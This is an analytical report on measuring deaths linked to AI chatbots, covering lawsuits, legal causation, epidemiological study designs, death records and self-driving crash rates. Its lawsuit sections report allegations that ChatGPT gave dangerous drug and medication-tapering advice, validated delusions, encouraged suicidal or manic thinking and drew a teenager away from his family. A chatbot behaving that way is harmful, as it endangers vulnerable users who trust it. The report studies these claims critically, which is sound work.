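Families of people killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge filed seven suits against OpenAI in a San Francisco federal court on 29 April. They allege that the company supplied a dangerously defective product and failed to report the attacker to the authorities after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI had banned the account months before the attack, but its leaders decided that what they had seen did not amount to a credible or imminent plan. The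 suits depend partly on what the company's staff did, so a court could find OpenAI at fault even if ChatGPT's responses had not influenced the attacker. In May the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida.

Other suits concern medical advice. In May the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying that he had followed ChatGPT's advice about combining drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued in California. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures. No court has tested the claim that this contributed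 to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

Several plaintiffs survived. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's health advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A man with bipolar disorder says the chatbot encouraged the manic thinking that preceded his suicide attempt, according to Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026). A death count would leave out both men, although the alleged failures resemble those in the fatal cases.

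State governments have also sued. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, the first state to do so according to Rinkerman (2026), and its attorney general also opened a criminal investigation. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits against OpenAI, with many identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. A state can usually prove that a company misled consumers without proving that the product caused any particular death, so even if the states win, their cases might not confirm any entry in the table.

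### Why suits don't add up to deaths

Many of the 33 coordinated suits may concern people who are still alive, so the number of suits is not a count of deaths. Of the first eight suits against OpenAI, five involved a death. Tech Justice Law announced three more in October, of which only one involved a death (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Several suits can also concern the same event, as with Tumbler Ridge, and cases over the deaths of Adams and her son are in two courts.

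Searching the filings for "wrongful death" wouldn't give a reliable count of deaths. The lawyers' petition to San Francisco Superior Court lists wrongful death among the claims of Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, who were both suing over their own injuries. It also gives Joshua Enneking's age at death as 32 on one page and 26 on another. These are probably drafting errors and hardly matter to the cases, but nobody checks complaints for contradictions the way NHTSA checks crash records.

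Filing dates are a poor guide to when the harm happened. The four deaths in the November 2025 suits occurred between June and August, and the same lawyers filed all seven suits on one day because they had prepared them together. A monthly chart of new suits would show a jump in November that reflected those lawyers' schedule.

### Who reaches court

A death can lead to a lawsuit over a chatbot only if someone discovers that the person had been talking to one. The parents of a 29-year-old American woman found her long conversations with ChatGPT five months after she died. Police at a fatal crash can see that a car was involved, but nobody routinely checks a dead person's chatbot account, and families may not have the password.

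The family must then find a lawyer. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family told Focal News that the Lebanese investigators examining his devices gave them no information for three months. His father eventually reached lawyers in the United States, who filed suit in San Francisco in October. Families with less money or no English would have found this harder.

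Lawyers also look for clients. Edelson PC (2026), the firm representing the Raines, tells visitors to its website that they may have a claim if an AI chatbot harmed them or a loved one. By November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law were handling seven of the eight suits in the petition, and they told the court they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants". The number who sue will depend partly on how many cases the two groups can take on. The number of suits could therefore rise because lawyers hired more staff, or stay flat even if many more deaths occurred.

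A chatbot's popularity also affects its death count. ChatGPT accounted for 16 of the 23 deaths on LLMDeathCount, or 70%. The petition cites a March 2025 report that about 72% of people who used chatbots had used ChatGPT. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because many people use more than one chatbot, but a product that most users have tried would probably top such a list even if it were no more dangerous than its competitors.

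### What a chat log can show

A complaint is one side's account, and filing it doesn't prove what caused a death. Large numbers of complaints don't prove much either. The petition cites an earlier California proceeding of 600 suits over breast implants. Large studies later found no convincing link between silicone implants and the immune diseases that many plaintiffs elsewhere had blamed on them, though other injuries, such as ruptures, were real.

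The chatbot suits do have unusually detailed evidence, because chat logs record what the user wrote, what the chatbot replied and when. Investigators of car crashes seldom have such a detailed record of the preceding months. In the Raine case, the *First Amended Complaint* quotes ChatGPT telling Adam that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", and presents this as an attempt to draw him away from his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline.

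The defence can use the same logs. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides can quote accurately and still mislead, because each picks extracts from a very long record.

Logs also make it possible to count how often particular words came up. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. The count is evidence of what Mathias and ChatGPT discussed, but it can't show how he would have fared without those conversations.

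Further evidence should come from disclosure, when each side must hand over relevant documents. According to the petition, this was likely to involve terabytes of data and the questioning of at least 20 company employees. It could reveal what OpenAI knew about failures across all its users, which no single family's log contains. But protective orders, which the petition also mentions as likely, can keep such documents from the public, so a regulator might learn little unless the evidence came out at trial.

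### Two legal tests of causation

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Courts generally divide causation into two parts.

The first question is whether the defendant's conduct in fact contributed to the death. The usual test is whether the death would have happened without it. California courts ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor", which allows for several causes, though the claim generally fails if the same harm would have happened anyway. A jury could therefore find that both depression and a chatbot contributed to a suicide. The jury in a civil case only has to find this more likely than not, so even a verdict for the family would leave considerable room for doubt.

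The second part, proximate cause, is whether the link between the defendant's conduct and the death is close and foreseeable enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A deliberate act by someone other than the defendant can break that link, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as such an act. On that view, a company is not liable for a user's suicide even if its chatbot behaved badly.

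Many courts make an exception and hold a defendant responsible if its wrongdoing caused a mental state in which the person could not understand or resist what they were doing. Some also do so if the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a hospital has towards a patient, or if the suicide was a foreseeable result. The petition attributes each of the five deaths to harms including "AI-related delusional disorder", a description that would help the families argue for the first exception. To argue foreseeability, they can cite OpenAI's finding, reported by PolitiFact, that some users seemed to form emotional bonds with its more human-like chatbot.

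Four of the suits allege that ChatGPT's conduct broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and that the breach is itself proof of negligence. Frances and colleagues mention that a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for encouraging a friend's suicide. That case shows that a court can treat words as a cause of death, but it is less clear how a law about deliberate encouragement applies to software, or whose intention would count.

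The medical cases largely avoid this problem. Wan's parents don't allege that she meant to die. If she followed a schedule from ChatGPT, the main dispute may be whether stopping the medicine caused her fatal seizure. Doctors are used to judging that kind of question. Killings raise the issue of an intervening act again, because the killer's crime comes between the chatbot and the death.

### What the companies say in their defence

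OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families lose their strict product liability claims, which don't require proof that the company was careless. They could still sue for negligence. OpenAI's argument has some support because courts have usually treated software as a service. The families reply that their complaint is about design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate.

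Two other defences would protect companies even if a chatbot had contributed to a death. One is that the chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, which Conway declined to accept at an early stage of the Garcia case. The other is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. This law is hard to apply to chatbots because the company's own system writes the replies.

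The factual defence matters most for casualty statistics. Simpson, one of the psychiatrists, expects companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. That is plausible in some cases. People who are becoming psychotic or suicidal may well spend more time talking to a chatbot, just as they may call a helpline more often, and nobody would blame the helpline for every death that followed a call. Simpson expects experts to argue the point case by case, because there is little research to settle it.

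The families have answers to this, but they are not conclusive. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. This is his lawyers' account, and a teenager can hide distress from his family. OpenAI has called Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT "misuse". That may affect who is to blame, but a regulator who wanted safer products would still want to count the death, much as Nader wanted cars to allow for drivers' mistakes. According to Futurism, OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken over long conversations.

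### What settlements leave out

The Garcia case had gone further than most when it settled without a public finding on causation. The settlement doesn't confirm that the chatbot caused the death, because companies also settle to avoid legal costs and bad publicity. But it would be wrong to drop the case from a tally, because a company has the most reason to settle when the evidence against it is strong. If the strongest cases tend to settle, the remaining verdicts will understate how often families could have proved their claims.

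Confidential settlement terms can also hide unpublished evidence and the size of the payment, which would roughly indicate how each side rated its chances. Settlements with state governments are more often public and can require a company to change its product, but the states' suits against OpenAI are mainly about what the company told consumers.

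## How could anyone tell whether a chatbot caused a death?

Some people who use chatbots would die by suicide even if chatbots did not exist. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, according to *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention. At that rate, about 106,800 of those users would die by suicide each year, or about 2,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT about dying.

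If ChatGPT raised every user's suicide risk by 1%, another 1,068 users would die each year. That is about 60 times the 17 suicides of chatbot users publicly reported over about three and a half years. Those 17 deaths are also compatible with chatbots having no effect on suicide risk.

National suicide statistics would not settle the matter, because a chatbot's effect could be too small to distinguish from chance. Mengesha and colleagues use a figure that puts about 18% of ChatGPT's users in the United States, which would be 216 million people. *Suicide Prevention*, a page from the Pan American Health Organization, gives a North American suicide rate of 13.5 per 100,000. At that rate, about 29,000 of the American users would die by suicide each year anyway, and a 1% rise would add 292 deaths. The country has nearly 50,000 suicides a year, and chance alone commonly moves a total of that size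 by 200 or more. The world total is even less certain. WHO's estimate for 2021 is 727,000, another estimate is 746,000 with a range from 692,000 to 800,000, and WHO had good death-registration data for only 86 of 183 countries.

The example assumes that weekly users are a fixed group with the world's average suicide risk, and neither assumption is quite right. At the rate PAHO gives for the Andean countries, 5.1 per 100,000, the expected number of deaths would be about 61,000, and at the North American rate, 162,000. Users may also be younger than average, or more or less distressed. The global suicide rate used here is from 2021, though WHO's *World Suicide Prevention Day 2026* (2026) still lists the 2021 estimates as a key publication. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real effect.

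### Relative risk and attributable fraction

Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, would express the effect as a relative risk:

relative risk (RR) = rate of harm among users ÷ rate among the same kind of people without the product

A relative risk of 1 means no effect. From it they can work out the attributable fraction, the share of cases among users that would not have occurred without the exposure:

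attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

| Relative risk | Suicides among 1.2 billion users per year | Extra deaths | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 106,800 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.01 | 107,868 | 1,068 | 1% |
| 1.10 | 117,480 | 10,680 | 9% |
| 2.00 | 213,600 | 106,800 | 50% |

The bottom row cannot be true of users as a whole. Doubling the risk for all American users would add about 29,000 deaths a year and raise the national total by more than half, an increase that would be obvious. Existing statistics can therefore rule out an average effect that large, but not one that kills a thousand people a year.

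An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a chatbot doubled the risk for one user in a hundred and didn't affect the rest, its relative risk would be 1.01, the same as if it had raised everyone's risk by 1%. The two cases would need very different remedies.

### Why some courts look for a doubling

A court has to decide what caused one person's injury. In *Differential Etiology*, Sanders, Faigman and colleagues separate general causation, whether an exposure can cause an injury in anyone, from specific causation, whether it caused this plaintiff's injury. In their example, a woman developed diabetes after taking a cholesterol drug. Even if the drug can cause diabetes, it may not have caused hers, because she was also at an age when the risk rises, was overweight, and had high blood pressure and a diabetic parent. No science deals directly with the cause of a single case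 like hers, so experts mostly reuse the studies of groups that address general causation.

Some American courts use relative risk to decide whether an exposure caused an individual case, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain to federal judges in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*. If the relative risk is exactly 2, half of the cases among exposed people would have happened anyway. Above 2, more than half of those cases are attributable to the exposure, so it is more likely than not to have caused any one typical case, which meets the civil standard of proof. The guide's 2025 edition carries over much of the older text, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, a defence lawyer's commentary.

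The same lawyer's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists a breast-implant case in which the court dismissed a relative risk of 1.24 (an attributable fraction of 19%) as not worth serious consideration. But courts disagree about whether a relative risk of 2 is a requirement or just a starting point. Green and colleagues add that the arithmetic makes sense only if the exposure causes the harm and the plaintiff resembles the people in the study.

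A relative risk below 2 doesn't rule out the exposure as the cause, either. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, treats the attributable fraction as a lower bound on the probability that the exposure caused an individual's illness. One reason is that, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out, courts also count a cause that made an event happen sooner, and an exposure can hasten many deaths while barely changing the overall rate.

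If ChatGPT raised every user's risk by 1% (a relative risk of 1.01), it would cause more than a thousand deaths a year. Yet no family could win a lawsuit on the statistics alone, because the chance that ChatGPT caused any particular user's death would be only about 1%. A reliable estimate of the total would be enough for a regulator, as it is with road deaths.

### Comparing the dead with the living

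A case-control study starts from the deaths. Researchers might take 1,000 people who died by suicide and 1,000 living people of the same age, sex and region, and find out how many in each group had used a chatbot heavily in the previous three months. Suppose 300 of the dead and 200 of the living had. The odds of heavy use would be 300 to 700 among the dead and 200 to 800 among the living. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, which is close to the relative risk because suicide is rare.

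With this design, nobody has to follow millions of users and wait. It does need chat logs, or at least usage records, for both groups, because asking relatives would not be good enough. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the 29-year-old American whose parents later found her conversations had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An interviewer who asked her family would probably have misclassified her chatbot use. AI companies would have to match their accounts to death records, and the living controls would have to agree to share their logs or usage records.

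Even with perfect logs, distress could create a misleading link between chatbot use and death. Green and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which drinkers develop emphysema twice as often as non-drinkers. When the researchers separate smokers from non-smokers, they find that about 8% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers develop the disease, whether or not they drink. Drinkers have more emphysema only because more of them smoke, a problem epidemiologists call confounding. Similarly, if desperation leads people to use chatbots, researchers could find an odds ratio of 1.7 even if chatbots caused no deaths. They can adjust for a diagnosis of depression, but medical records seldom show how distressed someone was in a particular week.

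Comparing a person with themselves removes part of this problem. Researchers could compare chatbot use in the week before a suicide attempt with the same person's use two months earlier. Family history, personality and long-standing illness are the same in both weeks, so they cannot explain a difference. A lost job or a break-up still could, since it might increase both chatbot use and suicide risk. Choosing the comparison week is also difficult. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis, so a week too close to the attempt may already include the harm. Using an earlier week reduces that risk but leaves more time for other things in the person's life to change.

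### When a company changes the model

Sometimes a company changes many people's exposure to a chatbot at once, for reasons unrelated to any one user's state of mind. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame, with GPT-5. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds before and after the Character.AI change, since other influences on the two groups should be similar.

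These natural experiments rarely give clear results. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users within days, after complaints, and a teenager shut out of one app can open another. Companies also tend to introduce several safeguards together after a scandal, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

Small effects would also be hard to detect. Suppose a new model reached every American user on the same day and researchers could identify the users among the dead. With about 29,000 suicides expected among users in the year before and as many in the year after, chance alone would typically shift the ratio between the two years by about 0.8%. A 1% effect would be hard to distinguish from chance, but a 5% effect would be detectable if nothing else that influences suicide had changed.

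A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning people at random to use the product or not, but suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about half a million people for a year. To detect a 1% increase, they would need about 3.5 billion people, nearly three times as many as use ChatGPT.

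Only the companies could run trials anywhere near that size. They already release new versions to some users before others. If a company chose those users at random, matched its accounts to death records and followed about 37 million people for a year, it could detect a 10% difference in suicides between two versions. This would compare one product with another, but it would not show whether having chatbots is better than not having them. The obstacles are privacy, consent and the company's likely reluctance to create evidence against itself.

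### What researchers have measured so far

The existing trials measure loneliness and mood. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, a small effect, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. Emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change significantly, and suicidal thoughts were not among the outcomes.

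The result warrants caution because the people who finished the trial may have differed between the two groups. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Participants also knew what they were giving up, and all had said they would do it for $40 a week. Still, the finding is interesting because 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. If chatbots make people lonelier by replacing small exchanges like these, a death to which loneliness contributed might leave nothing alarming in the chat log.

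Other trials have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier. But the participants chose how much to chat, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

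The best-known study of patients comes from Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how psychiatrists searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings. The words appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two assessors judged the notes on 38 of them compatible with harm, including 11 patients with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

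Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give a valid rate. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number could be far higher, and nobody knows how the 38 would have fared without chatbots. The university attributes part of the rise over time to greater awareness among staff and says the study does not prove causation. The OECD's incident monitor was less careful in its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), which refers to chatbots whose use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

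Smaller studies suggest how harm might happen. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm and found delusions in 102 of them. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the false belief. By contrast, *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, found three whose suicidal thoughts worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. Three cases prove very little, but they suggest that making chatbots less agreeable could hurt some users while protecting others.

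None of this evidence gives a relative risk of death. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and reports that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In October 2026, a new coalition of psychologists and campaigners listed fatalities among the subjects that urgently need research, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

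### Grading one death at a time

Drug regulators also receive reports of deaths that a product may have caused, and they have a routine for grading the reports. WHO's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala publishes a scale with four main grades, plus two for reports with too little information.

| Grade | What the assessor needs to find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement after stopping the drug and, if necessary, recurrence on restarting it |
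| Probable | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, improvement after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other explanations are plausible |

The 1981 Naranjo scale assigns points to the answers to similar questions. A man with long-standing depression might die by suicide after his chatbot use grew from minutes to hours a day and his despair deepened with it. The case would score two points because the death followed the exposure, one because the reaction grew with the dose, and one because objective evidence confirms the event. It would lose one point because depression alone could have caused the death. The total would be three, which falls in the "possible" range of one to four points.

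If the same man's death had no other plausible cause, that answer would add two points instead of subtracting one, giving him a score of six, which is "probable". The grade therefore depends on whether something else could explain the death, which families and companies dispute in court. Stopping and restarting the exposure could settle the question for a rash. This test is impossible after a death, but it can help with survivors. Green and colleagues cite *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi*, in which an American appeals court accepted expert testimony based partly on such tests, without any epidemiological study.

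Chat logs would help an assessor establish when and how much a person used a chatbot, but there will often be a rival explanation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As its title indicates, a drug also contributed to the episode.

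In drug safety, graded reports are used mainly to detect possible harms. A cluster of "probable" cases justifies a study or a warning, but the cases do not add up to a death toll because doctors report only some of what they see. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) found no systematic monitoring of chatbots and called for continuous surveillance like that for medicines. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, puts case reports from clinicians first among his proposals in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Such reports would be more useful than newspaper stories because a clinician can examine the patient's history, but they would miss anyone who never saw a clinician.

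### What death records leave out

A death certificate records the medical cause of death and whether the death was natural, an accident, a suicide or a homicide. The international codes for suicide describe the method and have no category for what the person had been reading or whom they had been talking to.

The United States also has the National Violent Death Reporting System, which combines death certificates with police, coroner and medical examiner reports. It records circumstances such as a recent bereavement or money problems, and includes a short written account of each death. It appears to have no standard field for chatbot use, so a chatbot would appear in the data only if an investigator mentioned it. In England and Wales, a coroner who believes that action could prevent future deaths must report the matter to someone able to act. These reports are usually public and could name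 a chatbot company, but they too depend on someone having checked the dead person's phone.

The obvious reform, adding a box about chatbot use to the form, would achieve little if the box were badly designed. If well over half of Americans use ChatGPT every week, many of those who die by suicide will have used it too, so a simple "yes" would mean almost nothing. Road-death files have a similar problem with alcohol, which is why they give the amount in the blood. It would be more useful to record how much the person used a chatbot, which product it was, and whether they had discussed suicide with it. The form would also need to separate "no use found" from "nobody checked". Otherwise, every death that police did not investigate closely would count as evidence that chatbots are safe.

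### Deaths that chatbots prevent

Chatbots may also keep some people alive. Supporters most often cite a figure from Maples and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 1,006 student users of Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them, or 3%, said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that 90% of the users were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, and suggests that such apps may be a lifeline for students in distress.

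The evidence for benefit has the same weakness as the evidence for harm. Suicidal thoughts often pass, and the student survey had no comparison group, so even sincere accounts may not show that the chatbot helped. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot designed for mental health. Their depression and anxiety fell considerably within ten weeks, but people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. The developer also took part in the research. In the Danish records, 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively for their mental health, compared with the 38 who showed signs of harm.

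A gross count includes every death to which a chatbot contributed, while a net count subtracts the deaths it prevented. Suppose ChatGPT caused 3,000 suicides a year and prevented 2,000. A perfect population study would find 1,000 extra deaths and a relative risk of about 1.01. If ChatGPT instead caused 2,000 and prevented 2,000, the study would find a relative risk of 1 and an attributable fraction of zero, although 2,000 people would have died because of the product.

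NHTSA reports gross road deaths, without subtracting the patients whom cars carried to hospital in time. Airbags are a closer comparison for chatbots, because early designs killed some children and small adults while saving many more people. NHTSA tracked those deaths separately, and in 1997 it allowed manufacturers to fit less forceful airbags. A net figure would have justified keeping airbags but obscured the need to change their design.

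Regulators have reason to want both the net effect, to decide whether teenagers should have access to chatbots, and the gross count, to find dangerous faults. Relying on the gross count alone could encourage the wrong fix. A company could reduce the number of deaths linked to its chatbot by making it end every conversation that mentions suicide. If some of those users had nobody else to talk to, more people might die, and the gross count might miss those deaths because the chat logs would show only a polite refusal.

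## What should AI harms be divided by?

The number of AI harms in databases and lawsuits can double because the systems get worse, people use them more, or a larger share of the harms becomes known. Dividing by exposure would at least account for growth in use, but nobody publishes exposure figures for most AI products. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, management professor Michael Santoro (2026) considers this lack of data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

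Some uses of AI have no obvious unit to count. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), the denominator could be the number of fakes people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage, and nobody keeps a register of any of these. For hiring software, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. A regulator needs to know how many individual hiring decisions the software influenced, which employers don't have to disclose.

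### Three ways to count AI use in a hospital

Hospitals already record adverse events, so medicine ought to be one of the easier cases. Santoro describes three possible denominators.

The smallest unit is the model output, which is any prediction, risk score or warning the system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and current record systems can't trace a patient's injury to a particular one.

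A larger unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions, though better logging could fix that.

The largest is the patient encounter, meaning any visit or stay during which an AI system was active. Hospitals could estimate the number of encounters from existing data, but this count weights a visit in which AI did something trivial the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis.

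Suppose ten patients come to harm in a hospital where AI produced a million outputs, informed 50,000 decisions and was active in 5,000 encounters. The rate of harm is 1 in 100,000 outputs, 1 in 5,000 decisions or 1 in 500 encounters. All three are correct, but a company selling the system would presumably quote the first because it is the lowest.

The assisted decision looks like the best of these for judging how AI affects care, but it may leave out a system's failure to warn of a dangerous infection, because there is no recommendation for anyone to respond to. Even an accurate rate per decision would not show that AI caused the harm. Santoro notes that this would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked without AI. He also wants any rate broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

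### What self-driving cars report

Santoro thinks self-driving cars are the one kind of AI that largely avoids the denominator problem, since both crashes and miles are observable. He is right about the crashes, because NHTSA's Standing General Order has since 2021 required companies to report those in which the automated system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The order at first covered almost any physical contact. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage, bringing it closer to the one police use for human drivers.

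No federal rule requires companies to report mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. They also found 50 crashes by Cruise vehicles and ten by Zoox vehicles that were probably serious enough for a police report, but without mileage it is impossible to know how common crashes are for those companies (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

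Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total through March was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet is adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
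|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

Waymo's crash data come from its reports to NHTSA, while the human data come from police records, which miss many minor crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. It also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

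Two crash rates are comparable only if they count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A company that runs only one of the cars will record one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. Anyone who compares that with the rate of one crash per 200 miles will conclude that the company's car is twice as dangerous as average, when it is exactly average. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

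Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's claim with a different method. They removed duplicates from the 1,692 reports filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and read the descriptions of the remaining 977 incidents. They excluded incidents that weren't on public roads, weren't crashes or happened under manual control, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

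Two groups with different methods and different interests therefore agree that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but they differ on how often people crash. Waymo puts the human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 vehicles per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since Waymo's figure reflects the busy streets where its cars drive and the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Neither figure is wrong, so a company free to choose its own benchmark can considerably change how safe its cars look by comparison.

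Another choice is whether to count miles driven with no one in the car. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. A passenger might prefer a rate per occupied mile, but Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles were occupied.

### Deaths are too rare

Waymo's figures cover injuries because deaths are too infrequent to compare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate anything about deaths.

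Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no more dangerous than F, n has to be large enough that a fleet with a death rate of F would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, F is 0.000000011 and n is about 272 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would average three deaths over that distance and have none about one time in twenty. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 431 million miles.

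Waymo has now driven about 272 million miles, but this doesn't establish that it matches human drivers on deaths. The calculation assumes that none of the miles involved a death, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately from serious injuries. The company also says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths.

The national average is also a doubtful benchmark for robotaxis that work mostly on city streets. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough, half the original figure. A 2016 post on the blog Driverless Future raised the original figure to 291 million by counting fatal crashes nationally instead of deaths. Waymo had no fatal crash in the 50 million miles that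 Teoh and colleagues examined, but a fleet with the human rate in those areas would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record.

Matching the average is also a low standard. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement on that average. At Waymo's current pace, that would take about 55 years.

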